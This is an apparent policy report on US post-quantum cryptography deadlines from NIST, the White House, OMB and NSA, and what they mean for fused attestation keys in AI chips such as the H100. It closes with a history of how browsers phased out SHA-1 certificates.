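This reasoning applies well to a live attestation, but it rests on two practical assumptions. One is that verifiers will know when a capable quantum computer exists. A state that built one to forge signatures or read other countries' messages would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Discoveries about ordinary attacks don't necessarily become public in time either, as the disclosures of December 2026 showed. A fixed date protects verifiers against some of this uncertainty because it does not depend on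 anyone announcing a breakthrough.

The argument also assumes that organisations can disable the old method. A website can do this by switching to a new certificate, provided that visitors' browsers support it. For an H100, disabling the old method would end attestation unless NVIDIA had already given the chip a new key. A verifier with no alternative would have to either reject every such chip or accept reports that anyone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. This choice would be hardest if thousands of chips still depended on the old signatures.

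Moody and colleagues were stricter about code signing, the practice of signing software so that a device can check its origin before running it. Some devices check these signatures with code that nobody can update after manufacture. If such a device might still be in use when a capable quantum computer arrives, the draft advised designing it to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

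NVIDIA GPUs are an obvious candidate for this advice, because they start by running read-only code that authenticates the first replaceable firmware. A fused attestation key raises the same difficulty, even though the draft treated machine authentication separately and more leniently. That leniency suits systems whose operators can replace keys and algorithms. When the key is in the silicon, the manufacturer has to choose the algorithm when making the chip, years before any verifier would reject the signature. The draft did acknowledge the related problem that moving authentication to new algorithms may mean buying new hardware tokens, small devices that hold a user's keys.

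Under a rule of thumb known as Mosca's theorem, an organisation has to start migrating before X + Y exceeds Z, where X is the number of years data must stay secure, Y is the number of years the migration takes, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old cryptography. For a live attestation, X is close to zero, so the migration has to finish within Z years. But Y is large for AI chips, because it includes the time to design a new chip and the working life of the last one sold with an old key. If the new design took three years and the last old chips then ran for six, Y would be nine years even without delays.

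Based on NIST's experience, the draft put the time from publishing an algorithm standard to fully integrating it into information systems at 10 to 20 years. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, so full integration would come between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 date is near the early end of that range.

### What gives the dates force

A NIST report has little force on its own. NIST writes standards and guidelines, but agencies are told to follow them by the president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management.

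The 2035 date comes from National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in May 2022. The memorandum set a goal of "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035", which leaves agencies plenty of room. NIST's draft gave them even more by accepting that some systems might move later because of old equipment or lower risk, though it said others might have to move earlier.

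President Trump added firmer dates on 22 June 2026 with Executive Order 14412, which some websites misnumber as 14409. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), as the order is called, covers two groups of systems:

- high-value assets, which are information or systems that agencies have designated as especially important under an earlier OMB policy
- high-impact systems, for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could have what the government's scale rates as a "high" impact

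These systems must use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The extra year for signatures fits the argument that authentication can wait longer than encryption. The signature deadline still comes four years before NIST disallows the old signatures generally, and only one year after it deprecates them. For the most important systems, agencies therefore have only that year to decide for themselves whether to accept the risk of using the old signatures.

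Two days later, the OMB director issued memo M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), which divides the work into five phases. Agencies make inventories and plans in 2026 and 2027, then run pilots and move some priority systems in 2027 and 2028. They finish changing key establishment on priority systems between 2028 and 2030 and change those systems' signatures in 2031. The last phase covers everything else by 2035, taking account of risk and of which products vendors offer. The executive order itself doesn't contain the 2035 deadline, although Matishak and Martin attribute it to the order.

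The memo prioritizes more systems than the order does. Besides high-value assets and high-impact systems, it covers any system that an agency considers particularly vulnerable to a quantum computer. Agencies should include access-control systems that use RSA, ECDSA or any other listed algorithm. A confidential-computing service that releases a model's decryption key only to a chip with a valid attestation is arguably such a system. An agency that took this view would have to move the service to post-quantum signatures in 2031, even if the service was not a high-value asset.

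Agencies must also identify systems that can support neither post-quantum nor hybrid cryptography and prioritize them for replacement or decommissioning. If an H100 cannot get a new signing key, a system that depends on its attestation might belong in this group. Vought also told agencies to include the upgrades in their planned hardware replacements. This would let them avoid scrapping chips early if the normal replacement date came soon enough.

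The other instruction mentions attestation by name. A technical appendix states that cryptographic device attestation "must be migrated to PQC algorithms to prevent device spoofing" (PQC is post-quantum cryptography). The sentence comes in a passage on zero trust, a security approach in which a network checks every device before granting access, even one already inside the building. Vought's example is the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most laptops and servers. The wording is broad enough to include a GPU, but the passage sets no separate date and gives no instructions for chips with fused keys. It is still a useful precedent because a government has told its agencies in writing that they must migrate attestation to post-quantum cryptography, as they must websites and email.

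### Hybrid signatures and downgrades

The draft and the memo both allow a hybrid approach, in which a device signs the same message with an old algorithm and a post-quantum one, and the verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid. A forger then has to break both algorithms, which would protect a new AI chip against a flaw in ML-DSA alone. According to the draft, NIST's existing standards accommodate dual signatures if NIST approves at least one of the algorithms. This suggests that a chip could keep its elliptic-curve signature alongside ML-DSA even after 2035.

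However, Moody and colleagues warned that the added complexity of hybrids can create security risks, and that organisations usually have to migrate again later, to post-quantum algorithms alone. Vought called hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". An AI chip would have to hold two private keys and send two signatures, and every level of its certificate chain would need both kinds of signature for full protection.

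A verifier gets no such protection if it accepts either signature. If a manufacturer sells new chips with ML-DSA keys while its verifier still accepts old chips with P-384 keys, a forger who can break P-384 can pretend to have an old chip. Vought raised the general problem, known as a downgrade attack, and advised agencies to ensure they can configure devices to use only acceptable algorithms. Attestation becomes more secure only when the verifier rejects the old signatures. Selling new chips before then only reduces the number of machines that the verifier will later exclude.

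The executive order requires agencies to use post-quantum cryptography for digital signatures by the end of 2031, but it does not explicitly require them to reject quantum-vulnerable signatures after that. An agency might upgrade its own signing keys and still accept them from outside devices. NIST's "disallowed" status after 2035 is closer to a deadline for rejecting quantum-vulnerable signatures, if the revised SP 800-131A applies it to verifying new signatures as well as creating them.

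### How well the deadlines may hold

Agencies had until 22 October 2026, 120 days, to submit migration plans, and Vought required the plans to align with NIST IR 8547 or its successor. NIST published the final version five days after the deadline. The memo linked to the 2024 draft, so any agency that worked from the public text would have planned for P-384 and RSA-3072 to remain acceptable until the end of 2035. OMB expects agencies to update their plans, which limits the damage, but the episode shows that a late change in status can easily miss the people who have to act on it.

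Agencies were also poorly prepared. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) cites a 6 October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. None of the 24 large agencies it reviewed had fully carried out three preparatory practices. The auditors found gaps in cryptographic expertise, funding processes, testing plans and the inventories agencies need to locate RSA and retire it by a given date.

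The order and the memo set no penalty for agencies that miss a deadline and describe no waiver procedure. OMB will assess progress and can issue more guidance. This enforcement is weaker than a technical cut-off, where a program rejects the old signature whether or not users are ready. But it leaves room for old and low-risk equipment. According to EconoTimes, NIST left five years between deprecation and disallowance for the same reason.

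### The rule for contractors

The order could affect private companies through a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases. It gave the council that writes the regulation 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to publish a proposed rule. The rule would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards, including the applicable post-quantum ones, by 31 December 2030.

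As of 5 December, that deadline was still two weeks away. Publication alone will not bind anyone, because the council must still take public comments and issue a final rule. The order doesn't specify which contractors are covered, or whether the requirement would apply to all of a company's systems or only those it uses for government work. These choices matter more for AI chips than the headline date. A broad rule could cover cloud companies that rent GPUs to the government, which would give them a commercial reason to demand post-quantum attestation from NVIDIA. A narrow rule might cover a few separate systems and exclude the companies' main data centres.

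The contractors' deadline is also a year earlier than the one for signatures on agencies' own priority systems. NIST's post-quantum standards include two for signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so a contractor might have to change its signatures by the end of 2030 while an agency that uses its service has until the end of 2031. The council could remove the mismatch by defining which standards are "applicable".

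Even willing suppliers may have to wait for testing. In NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program, laboratories check that products implement NIST's standards correctly. The order gave NIST 180 days to revise the program to speed up validation. A manufacturer that adds ML-DSA to a chip may need this validation before agencies can rely on the new signature, so testing delays would shorten the time between the first suitable chips and the deadline.

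### Who is outside the timetable

The order's deadlines for priority systems and the OMB memo apply to civilian federal systems and exclude national security systems, which have a separate NSA schedule. The order is subject to available funding, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government over missed dates. For everyone else, NIST (2026) offers the report as a planning resource. A private company that runs H100s for its own customers can still accept P-384 attestations in 2036 without breaking any of these rules, and so can NVIDIA's attestation service when it serves private customers.

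A government scheme to check AI chips would be different, because a verifier run by a US civilian agency would be a federal information system. NIST's statuses would apply to the signatures the verifier relied on, which would be deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 even if the law creating the scheme had no provisions on cryptography. If the agency classed the verifier as a high-impact system, the order would require post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order would not impose this requirement on the chips' owners, but they would need hardware that met it to pass the check.

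## How does the NSA turn its schedule into a condition of purchase?

From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must comply with NSA's list of post-quantum algorithms, unless NSA notes an exception. NIST's timetable sets dates for using algorithms, while NSA also sets a date for buying products that contain them. Agencies then have five more years before they must use the new algorithms everywhere.

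According to Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, most systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run count as national security systems, including classified networks, GPS and weapon systems. NSA's director sets the cryptographic requirements for these systems and announced the current list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), in September 2022. The newest detailed rules are in the December 2024 edition of NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ*. The rules bind the systems' owners and operators, and vendors have to follow them only if they want to sell to those buyers.

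### The permitted algorithms

CNSA 2.0 allows little choice of algorithm. It consists of AES with 256-bit keys for encryption, SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing, ML-DSA-87 for signatures, and ML-KEM-1024, a lattice-based replacement for Diffie-Hellman key exchange. ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024 are the strongest versions of their algorithms, and NSA requires them at every classification level.

Vendors may also sign with LMS or XMSS, two hash-based schemes, but only for firmware and software. An LMS key is a large set of one-time keys. Each one-time key starts as a few dozen secret random values, and the signer hashes each value repeatedly to form a chain. To sign a message, the signer reveals one point on every chain, at positions that depend on the message's hash. The verifier hashes each point to the end of its chain and checks that the ends match the public key. A hash tree combines up to 2^25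 (about 34 million) one-time public keys into a single short value, the lasting public key.

A signer that uses the same one-time key for two messages reveals earlier points on some chains, and a forger may be able to combine these to sign a different message. The signer therefore has to keep a record, called the state, of which keys it has used. Restoring an old backup can silently erase part of this record.

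LMS and XMSS suit a manufacturer that signs occasional firmware releases in a guarded facility. They would work poorly on a GPU, which signs a report for every request and would need a tamper-proof counter that survived every reset. The NSA doesn't approve either scheme for attestations, so ML-DSA-87 is the only signature it permits for them.

NSA also excludes SLH-DSA, the stateless hash-based standard. *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 Guidance After NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Standards* (Ivezic, 2024) contrasts this with the German agency BSI, which recommends SLH-DSA in case of a breakthrough in attacking lattices. NSA prefers a short list because additional algorithms make it harder for products to work together. As a result, attestations in military systems would all depend on one lattice scheme. Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 make that somewhat riskier than it seemed in 2024.

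### Two kinds of date

A product that "supports and prefers" CNSA 2.0 uses the new algorithms whenever the other side can, but still works with older equipment. A product that uses CNSA 2.0 exclusively does not accept the older algorithms. The April 2024 edition of NSA's FAQ gave separate dates for these two stages. The last row of the table shows the general dates that NSA adopted in December 2024.

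| Equipment | Support and prefer CNSA 2.0 by | Use CNSA 2.0 exclusively by |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware signing | 2025, where available | 2030 |
| Web browsers, web servers and cloud services | 2025 | 2033 |
| Traditional networking equipment, such as routers | 2026 | 2030 |
| Operating systems | 2027 | 2033 |
| Niche equipment, such as constrained devices and large certificate systems | 2030 | 2033 |
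| Custom applications and legacy equipment | no date | update or replace by 2033 |
| General dates from December 2024 | new purchases comply from 1 January 2027 | mandatory use by 31 December 2031 |

The December edition omits the dates for each class and qualifies the general dates with "unless otherwise noted". Ivezic and *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a consultant's guide, still treat the 2033 dates as valid. But in March 2026 Stern presented 2031 as the default for all national security systems, with the sole caveat that particular product lines might get their own timelines. A cloud provider planning for 2033 should ask NSA to confirm the date in writing.

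The exclusive-use date matters more for attestation because of downgrade attacks. Stern compared encryption with authentication. If 99% of the devices on a network can use post-quantum encryption, about 98% of the connections between them are safe, since both ends must support it (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). But an attacker can still impersonate any device in the remaining 1% to every other device on the network. Stern concluded that "little short of revoking/expiring quantum vulnerable credentials" will solve this.

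Stern also sketched a schedule for an organisation starting from nothing. It would begin by buying only hardware with a post-quantum root of trust. A year later it would create a post-quantum root key, and the year after that it would issue post-quantum credentials to new devices while older ones kept the traditional kind. The next year it would switch its protocols and start retiring equipment that can't be upgraded. From the year after that, it would consider turning off the old root. The Pentagon's certificate service plans to create its post-quantum root in 2027, so on this schedule it might turn off the old one in 2030 at the earliest.

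### Why firmware signatures come first

The NSA told vendors to start changing firmware signatures immediately, and expected some long-lived products to switch in 2025, before validated ML-DSA was widely available. The NSA approved LMS and XMSS partly because NIST had already standardised them and set up testing.

The hurry has the same cause as the NIST draft's strict advice on code signing. The code that checks signatures often cannot be changed after manufacture. If a chip has RSA-checking code in read-only memory and its manufacturer later switches to LMS, the chip cannot check the new signatures and will keep accepting RSA signatures, including forged ones.

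With a fused attestation key, the signing side is fixed instead, while the verifier is ordinary software that its operator can update. This makes a cut-off much easier to enforce, because the operator can reject every P-384 attestation from a chosen day. By contrast, if a chip's firmware-checking code is permanent, the only way to stop it from accepting firmware with a forged RSA signature is to take the chip out of service. Chips excluded by an attestation cut-off would still compute, but they could no longer prove their identity or state to that verifier, so the burden would fall on their owners.

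NSA's argument for starting early applies equally to fused keys, but NSA set an early date for firmware signatures and not for hardware identity keys. Stern came closer to covering those keys in 2026 by asking vendors to make all new hardware at least upgradeable to full quantum resistance. That would probably require a post-quantum signature at the root of trust.

### From policy to purchase order

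The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets the underlying rules. Its Policy 15 specifies the permitted algorithms and the transition dates. Under its Policy 11, commercial products agencies buy to protect information on these systems must meet the requirements of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a program NSA manages.

NIAP uses a "protection profile", a set of testable requirements, for each type of product. A commercial laboratory tests the product against the profile. NIAP then validates the laboratory's results, certifies the product and adds it to a Product Compliant List (DoD Inspector General, 2025). By changing a profile, NIAP can therefore change what agencies may buy without checking each purchase. Stern said that by the end of 2026 NSA would rewrite all the profiles it had written. He said every new profile would require post-quantum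 protection for updates, and many would require full quantum resistance.

A related program, Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), lets agencies protect classified information with commercial products arranged according to an NSA design. Once NSA removes a product from the approved list, agencies cannot register new solutions that contain it, and existing users have two years to replace it, according to NSA's *Archived Components List*.

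For CNSA 2.0, the steps are:

1. Until 31 December 2025, NSA enforced no move to the new suite. A system that already had a NIAP or CSfC validation keeps its approval for the life of that validation.
2. From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions must comply.
3. By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support CNSA 2.0.
4. By 31 December 2031, they must use its algorithms.

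The last three steps apply unless NSA notes an exception. Equipment already in use also needs an upgrade unless its owner has a waiver. The officials who authorise systems to operate must report deviations to NSA, and a system stays on the list of vulnerable systems as long as any component needs an old algorithm to work securely. A single rack of GPUs with P-384 identities could therefore keep a whole system on that list.

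Waivers may not last. When CNSS updated Policy 15, it revoked the previous eight years of waivers at once. Owners of systems that did not meet the older suite, CNSA 1.0, had 90 days to request a new waiver or six months to comply with CNSA 2.0. They could not comply by adopting CNSA 1.0, which would have meant paying for two migrations.

### NIAP's earlier date

NIAP has since set its own dates in Policy Letter 33. According to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, a summary of the letter by the testing laboratory atsec, from 1 January 2027 NIAP will accept products for evaluation only if they meet at least CNSA 1.0, which includes P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA but excludes P-256. From 1 January 2028, every cryptographic function in a newly submitted product must comply with CNSA 2.0. Products already under evaluation can still join the list until 1 January 2029.

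The laboratory describes the 2028 date as two years early because it had expected mandatory compliance by 2030, but the date is a year later than the deadline in NSA's purchase rule. A firewall with P-384 signatures could enter evaluation in December 2027 and join the approved list in late 2028, almost two years after new purchases were supposed to comply with CNSA 2.0. This gap probably exists because NSA allows exceptions in individual profiles, so a product can meet its profile in 2027 while some of its functions still use older algorithms.

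According to atsec, the main reason for NIAP's timing is Executive Order 14412, which sets the civilian deadlines of 2030 and 2031. Atsec also mentions progress in quantum computing and AI, including the attack on HAWK. The order exempts national security systems, so it cannot have forced the change directly. But civilian agencies can also choose products from NIAP's list, and they need compliant ones on sale well before their deadlines.

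NIAP will also reward vendors that move early by giving fully compliant products the highest priority for validation and products that meet neither suite the lowest. It will eventually archive non-compliant products already on the list, but has not yet set a date. Archiving matters most to vendors with older products, since a deadline for new evaluations does not remove products already approved.

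### What changed in June 2026

On 12 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which strengthened the authority behind these rules. It makes Policy 15 the commercial cryptographic standard for all national security systems, including those of civilian agencies. Agencies must comply with CNSS directives and update an inventory of their national security systems every year. According to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026), the framework also covers contractors that operate such systems for an agency.

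NSA's director can also set the standard through interim guidance, without waiting for the committee to rewrite its policy. The director can respond to a reasonably suspected threat with an emergency directive requiring an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system. If someone began forging P-384 signatures, NSA could presumably order military verifiers to reject all P-384 signatures at once. Emergency directives existed before 2026, but the memorandum confirms the power and places it alongside a binding algorithm standard.

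On 23 June the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, released its *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026), which applies the same two final deadlines to all the department's systems, including those outside the national security category. Systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or leave service, and must use it by the end of 2031, unless otherwise noted. The department's press release, *Securing Global Dominance*, instead gives 2030 as the date for high-impact systems and 2031 for the entire force.

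Under the strategy, a migration is not complete if it changes encryption but leaves authentication vulnerable, or if an old algorithm still protects critical data anywhere along its path. The department plans to replace security hardware such as Trusted Platform Modules, and to test its networks for equipment that lets connections fall back to old algorithms. It expects the transition to be largely invisible to users of commercial clouds. That is plausible for web traffic, but it would not be true of a cloud whose GPUs had elliptic-curve keys fused into them, because the provider would have to replace the hardware.

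### How ready buyers and vendors are

Agencies report their progress to NSA, so the public evidence on compliance is mostly indirect, and it does not suggest that they are ahead of schedule. NSA acknowledged that revoking the old waivers would force several systems to modernise. In November 2025, just over a year before the purchase rule would take effect, the Department of War was still asking its components to name people to lead the migration and was preparing a department-wide inventory of cryptography. Some supporting standards were also late. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026) specifies how to use the suite in the certificates that every attestation chain needs, but it was still a draft in July 2026.

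Vendors also have to wait for their cryptographic modules to be validated. In December 2024 Ivezic estimated that this took 12 to 18 months and that the queue was growing. By mid-2026, *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* estimated about 18 months or longer. At 18 months, a module that entered the queue in June 2026 would come out at the end of 2027, a year after the purchase rule began. Consultants and testing laboratories profit from urgency, but the government effectively acknowledged the delay when it ordered faster validation.

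For stateful signature schemes, NSA wants signers to keep the state in dedicated hardware and to prevent backups from reusing it. Operators of national security systems who sign code themselves need validated hardware and cannot get a waiver. NSA is more flexible with commercial vendors. If a product only checks signatures, its algorithm must be tested, but the whole module doesn't need validation. Stern (2024) told a NIST mailing list in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* that NSA had added details on such flexibility after feedback, to help vendors meet its dates.

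In reply, the cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson said that NSA's original document had not made clear that it barred multi-tree versions of LMS and XMSS. In those versions, one tree of keys signs the roots of others, so each site can hold its own tree. NSA suggests ML-DSA for signing across several sites, but vendors that wanted it had to wait for validated products. NSA had given firmware signing its earliest date while excluding the hash-based option that best suited some large vendors.

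### An AI accelerator bought in 2027

NSA's FAQ has no entry for AI accelerators, so applying it to one takes some inference. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to buy a GPU in March 2027 for a classified data centre, and the GPU uses the same cryptography as an H100.

| Function | Algorithm in the GPU | What CNSA 2.0 requires | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring firmware | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512, or SHA-3 inside the hardware | yes |
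| Checking firmware signatures | probably 3,072-bit RSA | LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87 | no |
| Signing attestations | probably ECDSA on P-384 | ML-DSA-87 | no |
| Agreeing on session keys | Diffie-Hellman | ML-KEM-1024 | no |
| Encrypting traffic | 256-bit AES | 256-bit AES | yes |

The GPU would fail on every function that uses public-key cryptography, so the agency would need an exception. It could look for one in an applicable protection profile or ask the NSA for written guidance.

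The GPU is less certain to need a NIAP listing. Policy 11 covers products that provide security functions or depend on them. It probably covers a GPU that uses confidential computing to protect classified data, but might not cover one that only does arithmetic inside a guarded building. NSA's archived CSfC list has categories for browsers, firewalls and certificate authorities, but none for accelerators, which suggests there may be no suitable profile for testing a GPU. Policy 15 would still govern the algorithms, and the official who authorises the data centre would have to report any deviation.

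A newer chip might check its firmware with LMS but keep a fused P-384 identity. This chip could meet the minimum that Stern described for the new profiles, so an agency might be able to buy it in 2027. But if the chip could not get a post-quantum identity, it could not fully support CNSA 2.0, and the agency would have to phase it out by the end of 2030, after less than four years of use.

Full compliance would also require ML-DSA-87 for the other signatures the verifier relies on, including those on the certificate chain, the reference values and any CPU attestation.

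NSA tells operators to configure components to accept only CNSA 2.0 algorithms as products mature. This implies that a verifier must stop accepting RSA and elliptic-curve signatures by 31 December 2031, unless NSA notes an exception. NIST disallows those signatures four years later.

An agency could avoid the purchase rule by buying its GPUs in December 2026. It would gain little, because equipment already in use has the same 2030 phase-out date.

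## How did browsers stop accepting SHA-1 certificates?

Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's browsers stopped accepting public websites' SHA-1 certificates between January and May 2017, a little over three years after Microsoft announced the first dates. Browser makers needed only a software update to enforce the change. Once the update reached a user's computer, the browser showed an error page for websites that still relied on a SHA-1 certificate. NSA, by contrast, has to enforce its schedule through purchasing rules and reports from officials.

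The verifiers in this case were browsers, and the signers were certificate authorities, the organisations that issue website certificates. Each maker of a browser or operating system decides which authorities' root keys its software trusts. It can therefore impose conditions on the authorities, because their certificates have little commercial value without that trust.

### From a collision to a forged certificate

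A certificate authority signs the hash of a certificate, so its signature is also valid on any other certificate with the same hash. Cryptographers call two different files with the same hash a collision.

SHA-1 produces 160-bit hashes. If it had no weaknesses, finding a collision (two inputs with the same hash) would take about 2^80 attempts. This is far below 2^160 because any matching pair counts, and 2^80 hashes form about 2^159 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described an attack that needed only about 2^69 steps. Nobody carried it out at the time, but it showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended.

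A forger could use a collision as follows:

1. The forger drafts two certificates. One is for a website that the forger really owns. The other names a bank's website, or gives the forger the powers of a certificate authority.
2. The forger adds specially calculated filler to both drafts until their hashes match.
3. The forger asks an authority to issue the innocent certificate. The authority confirms that the forger owns the website and signs the hash.
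4. The forger copies the signature onto the other certificate, and browsers accept it.

The forger also has to predict what the authority will add, such as the serial number, so random serial numbers make the attack harder. Researchers overcame this obstacle in 2008 with MD5, an older hash function, and obtained a fraudulent certificate that browsers would have accepted. Sleevi (2014) told other Chrome developers in *Intent to Deprecate* that Chrome still took until December 2011 to drop MD5, sixteen years after the first signs of weakness.

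A forger can use a SHA-1 collision only if an authority signs a certificate after the forger has computed the collision. A cut-off date for issuing SHA-1 certificates therefore protects users even while browsers still accept older ones. Matching the hash of a certificate that someone else already holds would require a second-preimage attack, which is much harder, and nobody has a practical way to carry one out against SHA-1. An issuance cut-off would not protect keys already in use from a quantum attacker, who needs only the public key.

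Even after authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, a forger who obtained a signature before the cut-off can go on using it, and a single authority that breaks the rule can expose every website. Browsers solve both problems when they stop accepting SHA-1 certificates. Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) pointed out that a website can't protect itself just by replacing its own certificate. A forger with a fraudulent authority certificate signed with SHA-1 can create certificates for any site, and browsers will accept them until they reject SHA-1 altogether.

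### A recommendation without a date

In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, published its first common requirements for website certificates. The requirements recommended moving away from SHA-1 as soon as possible, according to the Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014). But authorities could keep using SHA-1 until most browsers supported a replacement, and old versions of Windows XP gave them a reason to wait.

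Competition also discouraged certificate authorities from moving first. Sleevi explained that an authority that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would lose those customers to a rival. Google's records suggested that the problem was growing. Of the certificates it saw in 2012 and 2013, 9.6% used SHA-1 and would remain valid beyond the start of 2016. The share was about 14% when Google extended the count into 2014.

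Microsoft was the first to set firm dates. On 12 November 2013, Microsoft (2013) announced that authorities in its root programme could not issue SHA-1 certificates for websites or for signing software after 1 January 2016. Microsoft planned to stop accepting SHA-1 software signatures without a trusted timestamp at the start of 2016, and Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates on 1 January 2017. In surviving replies under *SHA1 Deprecation Policy*, Microsoft staff explained that websites got more time because they would take longer to switch.

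According to InfoQ (2013), Microsoft planned to review the policy in mid-2015 and consider whether SHA-1 still resisted preimage attacks and whether a significant share of systems, such as embedded devices, could not switch. Sleevi thought this left so much room to change the dates that certificate authorities did not take them seriously. The authorities could still sell certificates that expired years after the acceptance cut-off, because the maximum lifetime was 60 months, falling to 39 months in April 2015.

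### Chrome's warnings

In August 2014 Sleevi proposed that Chrome start marking these long-lived certificates as insecure. He wanted to keep many websites from suddenly failing all at once because their operators had ignored years of emails. A browser warning would reach both operators and visitors while there was still time to act.

Certificate authorities objected. Bruce Morton of Entrust argued that the issuance cut-off would already prevent collision attacks. He saw no value in warning about the remaining certificates, because they would all expire by April 2019, before a second-preimage attack was likely. Sleevi replied that a browser could not tell when an authority had really issued a certificate, because the authority writes the start date itself. Some authorities already adjusted that date to avoid browsers' checks, and this weakness in the issuance rule mattered again in 2016.

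Jeremy Rowley complained instead that certificate authorities and their customers had planned for a 2017 deadline, and that Google was now penalising certificates that expired in 2016, even though Microsoft's policy allowed them. Sleevi answered that Google had discussed its plans with authorities at a meeting in February 2014. The two men read the minutes differently, which suggests that Google had not announced this part of the plan clearly enough.

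Cloudflare, which managed certificates for many websites, had been issuing three-year SHA-1 certificates to its customers because some of their visitors used Windows XP with Service Pack 2, which could not check the newer signatures. Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare said that replacing all of these certificates within weeks was not trivial, and asked for a delay until at least 2015. Sleevi estimated that 1% of users or fewer were affected. He also found it worrying that a company could not replace its certificates quickly, since Heartbleed, a software bug discovered that April, had forced many websites to do so.

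The plan that Google published in September was more gradual. Over three versions of Chrome, the warning depended on when a website's certificate would expire:

| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 (after the holidays) | Chrome 41 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | no change | no change | no change |
| January to May 2016 | no change | no change | lock with a yellow triangle |
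| June to December 2016 | no change | lock with a yellow triangle | lock with a yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | lock with a yellow triangle | blank page, as for an unencrypted site | lock with a red X, and "https" crossed out |

A website operator could remove the warning by switching to SHA-256, a hash function in the SHA-2 family. An operator who still needed SHA-1 for old devices could ask for a certificate that expired before 2016. The scheme therefore put the most pressure on operators whose certificates would expire after the date when browsers planned to reject SHA-1, less on those whose certificates would expire during 2016, and none on those whose certificates would expire earlier.

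Later that month, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted the same 2016 and 2017 dates in *Phasing Out Certificates with SHA-1 based Signature Algorithms* (2014). At first, Firefox warned only web developers, through a message in a technical panel that ordinary users rarely open. A staff comment under the announcement shows why website operators hesitated. When Mozilla switched its own download site to SHA-2, it lost 145,000 Firefox downloads a week and had to switch back temporarily.

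In October the industry made the issuance cut-off binding on all public authorities. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) banned new SHA-1 certificates for websites and subordinate authorities from 1 January 2016. It passed by 27 votes to one, with SECOM Trust Systems of Japan opposed. From January 2015 the rule also discouraged authorities from issuing SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2017.

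The ballot left existing root certificates alone, since browsers trust their own stored copies of these without checking a signature.

### A cheaper attack and a withdrawn extension

On 2 October 2015, three months before the issuance cut-off, the certificate authority Symantec asked the Forum for another year. *Ballot 152* (Andrews, 2015) would have let authorities issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016 if they expired by the end of that year. Entrust, Microsoft and Trend Micro endorsed it. Symantec said the extension was for a very small number of very large business customers. Coclin (2015), also of Symantec, later explained that some of these customers used public certificates in large systems unrelated to browsers, where moving off SHA-1 required new hardware or software.

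Days after the proposal, researchers published a new attack on one component of SHA-1. Netcraft reported that they projected 512 graphics processors could find a full collision in 49 to 78 days. Renting that computing power from Amazon would cost $75,000 to $120,000, about a tenth of earlier estimates. A criminal group could afford this, and anyone able to forge an authority certificate could impersonate any website. On 12 October, Andrews announced that Symantec and the endorsers had withdrawn the ballot.

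The new estimate also led browser makers to consider an earlier acceptance cut-off. Mozilla's *Continuing to Phase Out SHA-1 Certificates* (2015) suggested 1 July 2016 as a possible date. Two weeks later, *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (Pflug, 2015) said that Microsoft was considering June 2016. In December, Google said it was also considering an earlier cut-off.

The attack helped prevent a later deadline for issuing SHA-1 certificates, but it did not persuade any browser maker to cut off websites six months before the January 2017 date that many operators had planned for. According to Entrust (2015), Microsoft indicated privately that it would keep its original date and show milder warnings from about June 2016.

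### Devices that could not switch

On 1 January 2016, Firefox 43 began rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. Mozilla expected hardly anyone to notice, since public certificate authorities were no longer supposed to issue them. Within days, some users could not open any secure website.

Some antivirus programs, corporate security scanners, and other software inspect encrypted traffic by sitting between the browser and the website. They decrypt the connection and give the browser a certificate they have just created. Some products signed these certificates with SHA-1. Firefox rejected them because they were new, even if the website's own certificate was modern.

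Mozilla could not fix the problem with an automatic update because the affected copies of Firefox could no longer make the secure connection needed to download it. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) told users to download the new version with another browser or change a hidden setting. The new version accepted all SHA-1 certificates again while Mozilla worked out how many people were affected. Google had a similar problem when Chrome dropped MD5, and Sleevi had cited that experience in 2014.

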